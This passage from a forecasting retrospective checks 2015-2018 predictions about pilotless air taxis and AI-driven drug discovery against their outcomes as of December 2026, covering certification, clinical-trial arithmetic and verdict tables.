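Uber's first example was a trip from the Marina district of San Francisco to downtown San José, which takes nearly two hours by car in traffic and would take 15 minutes by air. A trip from Gurgaon to central New Delhi would drop from more than 90 minutes to six. Passengers would also need time to get to and from the landing sites. To cover a 45-mile commute in 15 minutes, the aircraft would have to average 180 miles an hour, including take-off and landing.

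Uber expected the first shared flights to cost about as much as uberX, its ordinary car service. It thought the fare for a 45-mile flight could eventually fall to $21, or 47 cents per mile flown and 35 cents per mile of the 60-mile drive it would replace. That fare would require manufacturers to build aircraft at a rate the industry had not reached since 1946. Uber assumed each aircraft would cost $1.2 million if 12 were built a year, $600,000 at about 500 a year and $200,000 at about 5,000. Manufacturers worldwide were then making about 1,000 civil helicopters a year. Each aircraft would also have to fly 2,080 hours a year, about seven times as much as the average commercial helicopter.

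The low fare also depended on removing the pilot. Uber expected pilots on the first flights, then a 10- to 20-year transition to aircraft that fly themselves, with one person on the ground supervising eight. Piloting made up about 36% of direct operating costs, and the pilot took up one of the four seats. Without a pilot, the remaining 64% of the cost would be spread over a third more passengers, if the same share of seats stayed full. The cost per passenger would then fall to about 48% of the piloted cost, before adding ground staff and extra sensors.

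Uber listed eleven barriers: certification, batteries, energy efficiency, speed and reliability, air traffic control, cost, safety, noise, emissions, landing sites and pilot training. Uber hoped automation would help with safety and the supply of pilots, but did not list it as a barrier. It called the shortage of landing sites the greatest operational barrier. A first fleet of 1,000 aircraft in three or four cities would need 83 sites, each with room for up to 12 aircraft, at an initial cost of $121 million.

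Uber thought all this was achievable "in the coming decade" if regulators, manufacturers and cities worked together. That prediction is too conditional to score, but the company soon gave firmer dates.

### The dates

At a conference in Dallas in April 2017, Uber announced demonstration flights in Dallas–Fort Worth and Dubai for 2020. By May 2018 it was aiming to carry paying passengers in 2023.

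Dubai planned an earlier launch. In February 2017 the head of its transport authority, Mattar Al Tayer, announced that one-seat pilotless aircraft from the Chinese company EHang would begin regular flights that July. No such service started. In September the authority held a test flight of a German aircraft, the Volocopter, with nobody on board.

Airbus promised much less. Its chief executive, Tom Enders, said in January 2017 that he hoped to fly a single-seat, self-flying prototype by the end of the year. The prototype, Vahana, first flew on 31 January 2018, for 53 seconds and without a passenger. Airbus ended the project in 2019.

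Kitty Hawk, a start-up financed by Google co-founder Larry Page, said in March 2018 that it hoped to run a commercial network of self-flying air taxis in New Zealand in as little as three years. It passed the aircraft to Wisk, a joint venture with Boeing, and closed in 2022 without opening the service.

Some people were sceptical at the time. Elon Musk, who made bold forecasts about driverless cars, told Bloomberg in February 2017 that he found it difficult to imagine flying cars working on a large scale, and worried about noise and falling parts. Rodney Brooks published his own doubts on 1 January 2018. But the best reason to doubt Uber's dates was already in its white paper, where it estimated that a new type of aircraft could take four to eight years to certify. Counted from October 2016, that gives 2020 to 2024. The 2020 demonstrations needed a working aircraft but not a certificate,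 while paid service in 2023 needed certification to go fairly smoothly. In February 2018 Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he expected a commercial service in five to ten years, which made 2023 the earliest date in his range.

### From 2023 to 2027

Uber never held its 2020 demonstrations. It sold the division to Joby Aviation, a Californian manufacturer, and invested another $75 million in Joby as part of the deal. Joby then aimed to start service in 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026), a review in the trade magazine Aviation International News. In November 2026, Joby and its main American rival, Archer Aviation, both moved their first US passenger operations to 2027 (Ryan, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, 2026). Joby had planned to carry passengers by the end of that year.

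Paid air taxi service was expected within five years in 2018, within three years in 2021, and is now expected in about one. The target date has slipped by roughly half a year for every year since 2018, and if that continues, the first paid flights will come in 2028. This is a crude extrapolation, but 2028 is also the year of the Los Angeles Olympics, for which Archer is preparing.

Joby eventually flew in or near the places Uber had named, with piloted test flights in Dubai in 2025 and demonstration flights in Texas in 2026.

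### Passengers without tickets

As of December 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not given any eVTOL a type certificate. AIN reported on 1 December that nobody had bought an eVTOL air taxi ticket during the year. According to a headline a week earlier, air taxi passengers were lifting off in New York and California. The two reports can both be true because the FAA lets manufacturers fly uncertified aircraft for limited purposes.

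One route is the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, which began with an executive order in June 2025. It pairs state and local governments with manufacturers and operators, who fly real missions before their aircraft are certified, and the FAA uses what they learn to write rules. The government picked eight projects in March 2026, and they now span 28 states. In the first missions, in July, two electric aircraft from Beta Technologies relayed a genetically modified pig heart from Blacksburg, Virginia, to Baltimore. Both aircraft were CX300s, which are not eVTOLs because they need a runway.

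The programme could lead to paid passenger flights before full certification. But Joby's chief policy officer, Greg Bowles, said those flights would depend on substantial testing in which FAA pilots evaluate the aircraft. Joby does not expect to finish preparing for those tests until mid-2027 at the earliest.

The other route is a market survey certificate, which lets a manufacturer show an experimental aircraft to possible customers. Uber explained in 2016 that companies could fly experimental aircraft for market research, "but not with paying passengers". Planetizen's *Passengers in New York, California lift off in air taxis* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story, says that Beta and Archer have begun carrying people under these certificates. That is probably wrong about Archer. Ryan reports that Archer's certificate covers only ordinary runway operations, and quotes its chief executive,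 Adam Goldstein, saying on 9 November that he plans to be the aircraft's first passenger in 2027. Beta has flown passengers in upstate New York and Vermont, but it can't have charged them under this certificate.

Dallas–Fort Worth, the American half of Uber's original plan, is no further ahead. Arlington, a city between Dallas and Fort Worth, dropped its plan to launch air taxis before the 2026 World Cup because it could not get FAA permits in time.

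Dubai still has no confirmed service either. In July, Moran (2026) wrote in *The flying taxi has been "five years away"* that a premium airport shuttle was set to open there before the end of the year. If AIN is right that nobody bought an eVTOL ticket anywhere in 2026, the shuttle had not started selling rides by 1 December. If it opens in the last weeks of the year, it will be more than nine years after the date Al Tayer gave.

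### Sightseeing in Hefei

China has gone further, with an aircraft that has no pilot. EHang's EH216-S has 16 rotors and two passenger seats, and China's aviation regulator gave it a type certificate in October 2023. In March 2025 it gave two companies, one of them in the eastern city of Hefei, operating certificates for paid flights, starting with sightseeing. By September 2026 EHang had completed more than 5,000 pilotless passenger flights in Hefei, according to a company executive quoted in *Anhui looks to commercialize passenger eVTOL* (闫, 2026). If they all took place during the trial, which has run for about a year and a half, that is around nine a day.

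The certificates have not yet led to ordinary ticket sales. When a reporter for the Chinese newspaper *National Business Daily* visited the Hefei site in mid-July, members of the public could book a flight through an app, but the site was still in trial operation and did not have approval to sell them tickets (吴, 2026, *商业化审批延后，亿航智能撤回全年营收指引*). EHang's managers confirmed in August that they were still waiting for approval, so this report is better evidence than Moran's headline, according to which sightseeing tickets for pilotless two-seaters were already on sale in two Chinese cities.

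In late June a light sport aircraft with a pilot on board had a serious accident in China. EHang was not involved, but regulators became more cautious about all low-altitude flying. *监管收紧致载人业务前景不明 亿航撤回6亿元年营收指引* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, reports that approvals and deliveries slowed across the industry. EHang withdrew its forecast of 600 million yuan in revenue for 2026, having earned only 17.3% of that in the first half. Aviation Week's *EHang Exports Sandbox Model To Vietnam Amid China Delay* describes the regulatory stall as "indefinite".

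Even with tickets on sale, the Hefei flights would not be the service Uber predicted. 陈 (2026) reported in *Testbetrieb für Passagierflüge in geringer Flughöhe tritt in Hefei in eine entscheidende* that the operator plans to start with sightseeing and add commuting and rescue flights later. A sightseeing flight can return to the park it started from, so it needs only one landing site and one well-tested route, and it can also wait for good weather. A taxi needs landing sites near both ends of the journey and has to save enough time over a car to justify the fare.

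The EH216-S would struggle to do that on a long commute because it has no wings. Uber pointed out in 2016 that wingless designs, including an earlier EHang model, would fly at only about 60 miles an hour and have a shorter range. At that speed, a 45-mile trip takes 45 minutes instead of 15, and the EH216-S can fly less than half that distance on one charge. For now its use is closer to that of a tour helicopter, though it might suit short hops across a river or a bay.

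### How certification works

To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the regulator on a certification basis, the set of safety rules that the aircraft has to meet. Those rules already exist for a conventional small aeroplane. An eVTOL flies like a helicopter for part of a flight and like an aeroplane for the rest, so the FAA has had to assemble a set of rules for it. They then agree on how the manufacturer will prove that the aircraft meets each rule, such as by a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight. The manufacturer runs the tests, changes the design if the aircraft fails one, and tests again. Towards the end, FAA pilots fly the aircraft.

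EHang's chief executive, Hu Huazhi, told investors in August that certification is only a first step. The company needs further approvals before it can sell rides. A production certificate shows that it can build copies of the aircraft to the same standard, and an operating certificate allows it to carry passengers commercially.

Uber estimated that a conventional small aircraft takes two or three years to get a type certificate and about another year to get a production certificate. Its estimate for a new type of aircraft was four to eight years, which allowed for writing the rules at the same time. It cited as a warning the AW609, a tiltrotor aircraft whose certification had taken as long as 20 years. Uber hoped that new standards, drawn up by industry and adopted by regulators, would speed up certification.

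The FAA took years to settle the rules. In 2022 it moved the certification of winged eVTOLs from the rules for small aeroplanes to a special class for what it calls powered-lift aircraft. It did not issue the main rules for training their pilots and operating them until October 2024. Even a company with a perfect aircraft would therefore have had great difficulty starting an ordinary US service in 2023 or for most of 2024. The FAA now says on its *Advanced Air Mobility* page that it has finished updating its regulations for powered-lift aircraft.

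But the aircraft weren't ready either, so some of the apparent regulatory delay is unfinished engineering that certification has exposed. In November 2026 Archer had yet to complete a piloted flight in which its aircraft took off vertically and switched to flying on its wings, the basic manoeuvre of a winged eVTOL. Joby is further along, but it still has more company flight tests to do in the first half of 2027 and has not announced a date for its type certificate.

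### Batteries, noise, landing sites and money

Uber's own figures show how heavily its plan depended on batteries. A 50-mile trip at 150 miles an hour takes 20 minutes at 71 kilowatts, which uses about 24 kilowatt-hours. Take-off and landing need 500 kilowatts for a minute each, which adds about 17 kilowatt-hours. Two such trips use about 80 kilowatt-hours, and Uber settled on a 140-kilowatt-hour battery to allow for reserves and a detour.

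Uber assumed that battery packs would store 400 watt-hours per kilogram, so the aircraft's pack would weigh 350 kilograms, about a fifth of the aircraft's total weight. At half that energy density, the pack would weigh 700 kilograms, nearly two fifths of the total, and leave little capacity for passengers. Today's packs store well under 400 watt-hours per kilogram, which favours shorter trips such as airport transfers. But take-off and landing use a larger share of the energy on shorter trips, and would use more than three quarters of it on a 10-mile flight.

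Noise has been less of a problem. Uber wanted aircraft half as loud as a medium-sized truck passing a house. In 2022 Joby published measurements, made with NASA, showing that its aircraft produced about 45 decibels when flying past at 1,640 feet. That is quieter than a normal conversation, but the aircraft is louder near the ground, and nobody has yet lived beneath hundreds of flights a day. Landing sites have not been tested at scale either. Companies are still building chargers and rooftop terminals in the cities they hope to serve, and a shortage of sites would limit a service's growth even after launch.

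During the delays, companies that couldn't sell rides also had to pay their engineers with investors' money. The white paper provides a fair sample for judging the effect, because it described six developers in 2016, before anyone knew which would last. Zee.Aero became part of Kitty Hawk, which closed. Airbus cancelled Vahana. Lilium and Volocopter, both German, filed for insolvency in late 2024. The other two, Joby and EHang, have avoided closure, cancellation and insolvency, but by August 2026 EHang's shares had lost about 95% of their 2021 peak value.

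### How far these were predictions about AI

Uber's 2020 and 2023 dates were barely predictions about AI, because a pilot would be flying. The aircraft that Joby and Archer now hope to launch in 2027 will also have pilots, so a wait for better autonomous flight software can't explain why they are late. Uber's missed dates mostly reflect problems with batteries, aircraft design, regulation and finance, rather than failed forecasts about AI.

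Dubai, Airbus and Kitty Hawk promised aircraft that would fly themselves, but even for these projects automation does not seem to have been the main obstacle. Airbus's Vahana flew itself only a month behind schedule, and EHang's pilotless EH216-S was the first passenger eVTOL to win a type certificate anywhere. The EH216-S follows routes that staff program in advance, and people on the ground monitor it. Its automation is much closer to an autopilot than to the neural networks that a robotaxi uses to recognise a cyclist, so its certification is weak evidence of whether AI could handle many air taxis choosing their own routes.

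Uber thought that self-flying aircraft might progress even faster than self-driving cars. The sky has fewer obstacles than a street, and the hardest moments, take-off and landing, happen at a few known places where ground sensors could monitor the aircraft. But Waymo's robotaxis now give more than 500,000 paid rides a week, while 吴 reported that EHang's whole EH216 series had made nearly 100,000 flights in total by August 2026. Uber had also cautioned that an aircraft in difficulty can't pull over to the side of the road.

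American tests of pilotless flight are at an earlier stage. Three manufacturers are testing it under the FAA's pilot programme, and only one of them, Elroy Air, is using an eVTOL, a cargo aircraft. Joby flew an automated Cessna across the country and back with a safety pilot on board, and says the pilot did not touch the controls on the eastbound crossing. Uber forecast that the move to pilotless flight would take 10 to 20 years. That period lasts until 2036 even when counted from the white paper, so the forecast is still open.

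### Verdicts

Joby's flights in Dubai and Texas count here as a late, narrower version of Uber's demonstrations because Joby had bought the Uber division that promised them.

| Who | When | What | Deadline | Verdict | Years late or early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | 2016 | Air taxis that fly without a pilot on board | About 2036 | Not yet due | – |
| Tom Enders, Airbus | 2017 | Flight of a self-flying, single-seat prototype | End of 2017 | Met late | About 0.1 late |
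| Mattar Al Tayer, Dubai | 2017 | Regular passenger flights in pilotless aircraft | July 2017 | Not met | 9 so far |
| Uber | 2017 | Demonstration flights in Dallas–Fort Worth and Dubai | 2020 | Met in a narrower form (by Joby, in Dubai and Texas) | About 6 late |
| Kitty Hawk | 2018 | Commercial network of self-flying taxis in New Zealand | About 2021 | Not met | 5 so far |
| Uber | 2018 | Air taxis carry paying passengers | 2023 | Not met | 3 so far |

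## Drug discovery: forecasts against clinical trials

Drug companies can't sell a drug until a regulator approves it. Regulators rely mainly on trials in people, which take about half the time from the first search for a molecule to approval. Between 2015 and 2018, many AI companies made promises about the earlier half, the search. Some also promised cures or cheaper drugs. By December 2026, some companies were finding molecules much faster, but no regulator seems to have approved a drug discovered by AI.

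### The promises

In July 2017 Exscientia, a British company that had just signed a deal with the drug maker GSK, told Reuters that its software could deliver drug candidates in about a quarter of the usual time and at a quarter of the usual cost. A drug candidate is a molecule promising enough to prepare for human trials. Drugs act on a molecule in the body, usually a protein, called the target. GSK hoped to cut the time between choosing a target and having a suitable molecule from 5.5 years to one. It set no date for reaching this goal, so the goal can't be scored.

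BenevolentAI, a London company, said in April 2018 that it had shortened early drug discovery by four years and could make drug development 60% more efficient than the industry average. Outsiders can't check the four-year saving without knowing when each project began. The 60% figure is also vague, but it covers drug development as a whole, so some sign of it should show up in finished drugs.

Berg, a company near Boston, developed a cancer drug called BPM31510 by comparing data from healthy and diseased cells. In 2015 its co-founder Niven Narain told reporters that the company's AI could halve the time and cost of bringing a drug to market.

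Recursion, a start-up in Salt Lake City, said in 2016 that it aimed to find treatments for 100 genetic diseases within about ten years. Its robots photographed diseased cells after dosing them with different drugs, and its software searched for drugs that made the cells look healthy again. Many of those drugs already existed, which made the aim more plausible, because a company that finds a new use for an old drug can skip some of the early work.

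Microsoft made the boldest forecast, telling the *Daily Telegraph* in September 2016 that it would "solve" cancer within ten years. It planned to do this partly by using machine learning to read research papers and partly by modelling cells as if they were computers. Jasmin Fisher, a Microsoft researcher, expected success with some cancers in five years and "definitely within a decade". In the same week Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan pledged $3 billion towards curing, preventing or managing all diseases by the end of the century, with AI among the tools. Their date was much safer because nobody can check the result until 2100.

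IBM's Watson for Drug Discovery searched millions of paper abstracts and patents for links between genes, drugs and diseases. Pfizer signed up in December 2016. IBM promised faster insights but no particular number of drugs. It stopped selling the product in 2019 because too few customers wanted it.

### From a target to an approved drug

After choosing a target, chemists look for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones, and test them in laboratory dishes and animals. Trials in people follow in three phases. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000. These sizes are US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

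*How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug maker Eli Lilly, gives widely used figures for typical durations, pass rates and costs in drug development before deep learning. The spending column is in 2008 prices and includes projects that fail. A company has to start about 24 projects to get one approved drug.

| Stage | Years | Share that pass | Spending per approved drug ($ million) | Main uses of machine learning |
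|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | 24 | Rank huge numbers of molecules by likely fit |
| Develop the best into leads | 1.5 | 75% | 49 | Propose new molecules |
| Refine the leads | 2.0 | 85% | 146 | Predict absorption and side effects |
| Laboratory and animal safety tests | 1.0 | 69% | 62 | Predict toxicity |
| Phase 1 | 1.5 | 54% | 128 | Few |
| Phase 2 | 2.5 | 34% | 185 | Help to select patients |
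| Phase 3 | 2.5 | 70% | 235 | Help to select patients |
| Regulator's review | 1.5 | 91% | 44 | Help with documents |

The stages add up to 13.5 years and $873 million. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) gives figures of up to 15 years and $2.6 billion. Much of the difference in cost is that the $2.6 billion includes the returns investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

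Machine learning can also help researchers choose the target, which happens before the first row of the table. A program can compare gene activity in healthy and diseased tissue, combine that with published research, and rank proteins by how likely they are to drive the disease. AI may do the most good here, because in most Phase 2 failures the molecule reaches its target but the patients don't get better.

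### How little a faster search saves

Suppose AI halves the time and the cost of the first three stages and changes nothing else. Those stages take 4.5 years and cost $219 million per approved drug. The company saves 2.25 years and about $110 million, so an approved drug takes 11.25 years instead of 13.5 and costs $764 million instead of $873 million. A 50% improvement in discovery has become a 17% cut in total time and a 13% cut in cost. (The cut in cost is closer to a fifth if we count lost investment returns, because the company spends its discovery money first and waits longest to get it back.)

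The table below compares this with three other improvements. Raising a pass rate saves money on every earlier stage, because the company needs fewer projects to get one drug through. For example, if 50% of drugs passed Phase 2 instead of 34%, the company would need only 68% as many projects through the end of Phase 2, and its spending on those stages would fall from $594 million to $404 million.

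| What improves | Years to approval | Spending per approved drug ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 | 873 |
| Discovery takes half the time and money | 11.25 | 764 |
| Discovery takes a quarter of the time and money | About 10.1 | 709 |
| Phase 1 pass rate rises from 54% to 87% | 13.5 | 718 |
| Phase 2 pass rate rises from 34% to 50% | 13.5 | 683 |

Even if Exscientia's claim were true of every project, total time would fall by only a quarter and cost by about a fifth. A moderate improvement in Phase 2 would save more money. Exscientia, however, promised only faster and cheaper drug candidates. Berg's promise to halve the time and cost of a marketed drug was much bolder, and no improvement in discovery alone could achieve it, because even if the first three stages took no time and cost nothing, the remaining ones would still take nine years and cost $654 million.

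### Candidates that companies dropped

In January 2020 Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo Dainippon announced human trials of DSP-1181, a molecule for obsessive-compulsive disorder. They said the search had taken less than 12 months, compared with an average of about four and a half years. This roughly matches Exscientia's promise to take a quarter of the usual time, though both figures come from the companies, and the claim about cost is harder to check. DSP-1181 had a good safety profile in Phase 1, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*, but Sumitomo dropped it.

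Exscientia also stopped work on EXS-21546, a cancer drug that had reached early trials. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a review of the field's failures, attributes the decision to a competitor's data, which suggested that drugs of this type might not work well. BenevolentAI's lead drug, an eczema cream called BEN-2293, failed to reduce itching or inflammation in a Phase 2 trial in 2023. In 2025, Recursion gave up REC-994, a drug for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after early hints of benefit faded over a longer trial. Verge Genomics used AI to find the target for an ALS drug, but the drug did not get past an early trial.

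The companies had raised money by saying that they would do better than ordinary drug makers, but their first drugs did no better. None of these failures shows that the software worked badly, and ordinary drugs fail in the same ways. EXS-21546 may have been an excellent molecule for the wrong target.

### Rentosertib, from target to Phase 3

The best evidence that AI can find both a target and a drug comes from Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue builds up in the lungs. Patients live an average of three to four years after diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the disease but can't stop it.

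Insilico's software identified the protein TNIK as a likely cause of scarring, and a second program generated molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's own paper, reports that it took about 18 months to go from finding the target to naming a drug candidate. This usually takes three to five years, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*. Insilico then tested the molecule's safety in a Phase 1 trial of 78 healthy people.

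In the Phase 2a trial, doctors at 22 Chinese hospitals randomly assigned 71 patients to four groups. One group took a placebo and the others took 30 milligrams of the drug once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking what. After 12 weeks the researchers measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60-milligram group and fallen by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), a summary from the lead investigator's hospital. Doctors usually regard a change of about 80 millilitres as large enough to matter to a patient.

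This is encouraging, but the groups were very small. The 95% confidence interval ran from a gain of about 11 millilitres to 186 in the high-dose group, and from a loss of 116 to a gain of 76 in the placebo group. The intervals overlap a lot, so chance could explain some or all of the difference.

The side effects also make the result harder to interpret. The hospital describes rentosertib as well tolerated and says that all the side effects went away when patients stopped taking it. But Buntz (2025), in *Insilico’s AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, reports that seven patients stopped because of liver problems, and that only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) on the highest dose finished the course, compared with 88% on placebo. Four of the seven were also taking nintedanib, an existing drug for the disease. Patients who took no other drug for scarring did best,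 with an average gain of 187.8 millilitres, but they were only part of an already small group. All the patients lived in China, and the 12-week trial was short for a disease that progresses over years.

Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports that Insilico skipped the larger Phase 2b trial that companies often run next to settle the dose, and went straight to Phase 3 in China. This saves time but risks treating patients for a year at the wrong dose. The first patient took the drug in September 2026. The trial will compare 52 weeks of rentosertib with 52 weeks of placebo in about 320 patients at 47 centres. The main results are expected in October 2029, according to the trial registry.

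Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said at a briefing that the company takes 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a candidate, but "after that, you’re moving with the speed of traffic" (Clinical Research News, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, 2026). Insilico started work on rentosertib in about 2019. If the Phase 3 trial succeeds and approval follows in 2030, the drug will have taken about 11 years, a modest improvement on 13.5 years.

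### Zasocitinib and the "AI-discovered" label

Zasocitinib, a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, is closer to approval. The disease causes thick, scaly patches of skin. The pill blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes signals within the immune system. Nimbus Therapeutics, an American company, discovered the drug and sold it to the Japanese drug maker Takeda for $4 billion up front.

Takeda compared zasocitinib with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two Phase 3 psoriasis trials with 693 and 1,108 patients in 21 countries. After 16 weeks, about 70% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 30% to 32% on apremilast and 11% to 13% on placebo (Atta, 2026, *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites*). On the stricter measure of completely clear skin, the rates for zasocitinib were 33.4% and 25.2% in the two trials, compared with no more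 than 4.3% for apremilast or placebo (Fierce Biotech, 2026, *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data*).

A third trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved drug that blocks the same enzyme. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that among 606 adults, 36.5% of those on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9% of those on deucravacitinib. A new drug rarely beats a recent drug from its own class by so much. The FDA is reviewing zasocitinib and should decide by mid-March 2027 (pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026)). The European regulator is also reviewing it.

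If the FDA approves the compound that Nimbus identified in 2020, headlines will probably call it the first AI-discovered drug. Some scientists already describe it that way, and *Advancing therapeutic frontiers*, a review of treatments for bowel disease, calls it "AI-designed". Takeda's Graham Heap told Dermatology Times that AI had let researchers design and screen many more compounds. But Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, said that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use".

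Tummino has a good case. A drug can fairly be called AI-discovered if researchers found its target or molecule mainly through machine learning. Nimbus did not need AI to find the target, because other companies were already working on TYK2. It relied heavily on physics-based simulation to find the molecule. This method uses the forces between atoms to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to its target, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data on molecules that chemists have already measured or simulated. Nimbus combined the two to assess more than 13,000 compounds. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, traces the project back to simulation work in about 2016. On this evidence, zasocitinib is a computer-designed drug that machine learning helped to find. It should not count as AI-discovered, though someone who counts any substantial use of machine learning could reasonably disagree.

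A third drug, GB-0895, fits the label only loosely. Generate Biomedicines says it used AI to make this antibody for severe asthma bind more tightly and last longer in the body, but the target was already well known. The company has two Phase 3 trials under way, with 786 patients planned for each, and the main results should arrive in late 2028 or early 2029.

### Whether any has been approved

AIAIAI.FYI last checked on 18 November 2026 and found no AI-discovered drug that the FDA had approved. Regulators in other countries do not seem to have approved one either. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib is still months away, and rentosertib has just entered Phase 3.

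Baricitinib, an arthritis pill from Eli Lilly, is an exception if new uses of old drugs count. In February 2020 BenevolentAI's researchers used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and suggested baricitinib. Large trials later showed that it reduced deaths among hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in May 2022. BenevolentAI's suggestion may be the most useful thing any of these companies has done for patients so far. But Lilly already had a safe, approved drug and a factory to make it, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly AI can produce a new one.

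### Pass rates by phase

Individual drugs can be unrepresentative, so it is better to count them all. Jayatunga and colleagues examined the pipelines of more than 100 AI-focused biotech companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials since 2015. Their broad definition included vaccines, old drugs with new uses, and ordinary molecules aimed at targets that AI had found. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports their main results, which were that 21 of 24 compounds passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 passed Phase 2.

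| Phase | AI-discovered compounds that passed | Rate | 95% confidence interval | Usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68% to 97% | 40% to 65% |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% | About 40% |

The Phase 1 result looks better than usual even after allowing for the small sample. The Phase 2 result covers only ten compounds, so AI-discovered drugs could be doing much worse than ordinary ones at this stage, or nearly twice as well.

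*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers a natural explanation for the two rates. Phase 1 mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which software has become good at predicting. Phase 2 tests whether hitting the target helps patients, and AI does not yet seem to make that less uncertain.

Andreas Bender, a drug discovery researcher, and his colleagues have a less flattering explanation for the Phase 1 results. They argue that most AI companies chose well-understood biology and familiar kinds of chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* calls the matter contested. Settling it would require comparing AI-discovered drugs with ordinary drugs aimed at the same targets, and there are probably too few AI-discovered drugs so far. The companies in the sample were also new and short of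 cash, so they may have had stronger reasons than a large drug maker to push a doubtful drug into the next phase.

If Bender is right, rentosertib's Phase 3 trial matters more for AI than zasocitinib's approval, even though zasocitinib has much stronger results. Software identified rentosertib's target, which no approved drug for lung scarring acts on. Success would suggest that AI can help with the stage where most drugs fail.

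### AlphaFold

Few of these promises were about predicting the shapes of proteins, which has since become the most famous use of AI in biology. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the chain's sequence. It won an international contest in December 2018, and a new version in 2020 was often about as accurate as laboratory methods. DeepMind released that version in July 2021 and had published more than 200 million predicted structures a year later. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

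Forecasters from 2015 to 2018 were too optimistic about drugs and mostly missed the breakthrough in protein structure prediction that was only a few years away. Structure prediction helps with a fairly small part of the route to approval, though. A chemist who knows the shape of a target can design molecules to fit it. In 2023 Insilico and its collaborators reported that they had used an AlphaFold structure to find a molecule that bound to a possible liver cancer target. They found it within 30 days, after making only seven compounds. This first molecule bound weakly, as first molecules usually do, and would have needed a lot more work to become a drug.

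AlphaFold has not yet clearly led to an approved drug. It could not have contributed much to zasocitinib, because Nimbus identified that drug in 2020, before DeepMind released the program. Laboratories had already worked out the structures of many popular drug targets. Researchers also can't tell from a protein's shape whether blocking it will help patients, and drugs that fail in Phase 2 usually fail because they don't work well enough in patients. A project that a company started with AlphaFold in late 2021 would reach approval in 2035 if it took the usual 13.5 years.

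DeepMind's owner set up Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with such tools. In January 2025 Hassabis, who also runs Isomorphic, expected its first human trials to start by the end of that year, but they did not. The company still raised $5 billion in 2026. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum welcomes the money but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases in the next ten years. The deadline for Microsoft's prediction about cancer had passed two months earlier.

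### What became of the companies

Most of the companies that made the promises have shrunk or disappeared. Recursion bought Exscientia in November 2024. BenevolentAI cut its staff repeatedly after its eczema drug failed, by 30% in one round, and left the stock market in 2025. BPGbio bought Berg's assets in 2023 and continued testing BPM31510. Recursion is still operating but has no drug of its own on the market.

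Insilico is doing best. It had named 22 drug candidates by June 2025, and ten of them had reached human trials.

### Is it too early to judge?

Even if AI drug discovery works, we should expect no approvals by 2026. A company that started looking for a molecule in 2017 and took the usual 13.5 years would get its approval in about 2030. Cancer drugs are slower still, spending an average of 10.8 years in trials alone, so a typical one that entered Phase 1 in 2016 would still be in trials today.

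A rough calculation suggests that the lack of approvals is weak evidence against AI. By Eli Lilly's figures, about 12% of drugs that enter Phase 1 are approved, and approval takes eight years from the start of that phase. Only AI-discovered drugs that entered trials by the end of 2018 have had that long. There were probably fewer than ten of these. Even with ten, there would be about a 29% chance that none had reached the market if they were as likely to succeed as ordinary drugs. If they were twice as likely to succeed, the chance would still be about 7%.

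The drugs now in late trials were also discovered with older software. Insilico chose rentosertib's target years before today's models existed. Nobody knows yet how often drugs designed in 2026 will pass Phase 2.

This is a good reason to withhold judgement on the technology, but it doesn't excuse the predictions, because the industry already knew in 2016 how long trials took. Recursion would have needed to produce 100 treatments in less time than one new drug normally takes. Even if it meant only treatments in human trials, more than 100 AI companies together had put just 75 compounds into trials by 2023. Microsoft's deadline also left too little time for trials. Exscientia's claim has held up better because it was about the part of the work that its software could speed up.

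### Verdicts

Exscientia, BenevolentAI and Berg described what their methods could do but gave no deadline, so this report judges their claims by what they had shown by December 2026. Berg's drug was already in human trials in 2015 and still has no approval 11 years later. That is more than half the usual development time by any estimate, so Berg's claim fails. BenevolentAI's claim about efficient development also fails, because the company has not brought a new drug to market.

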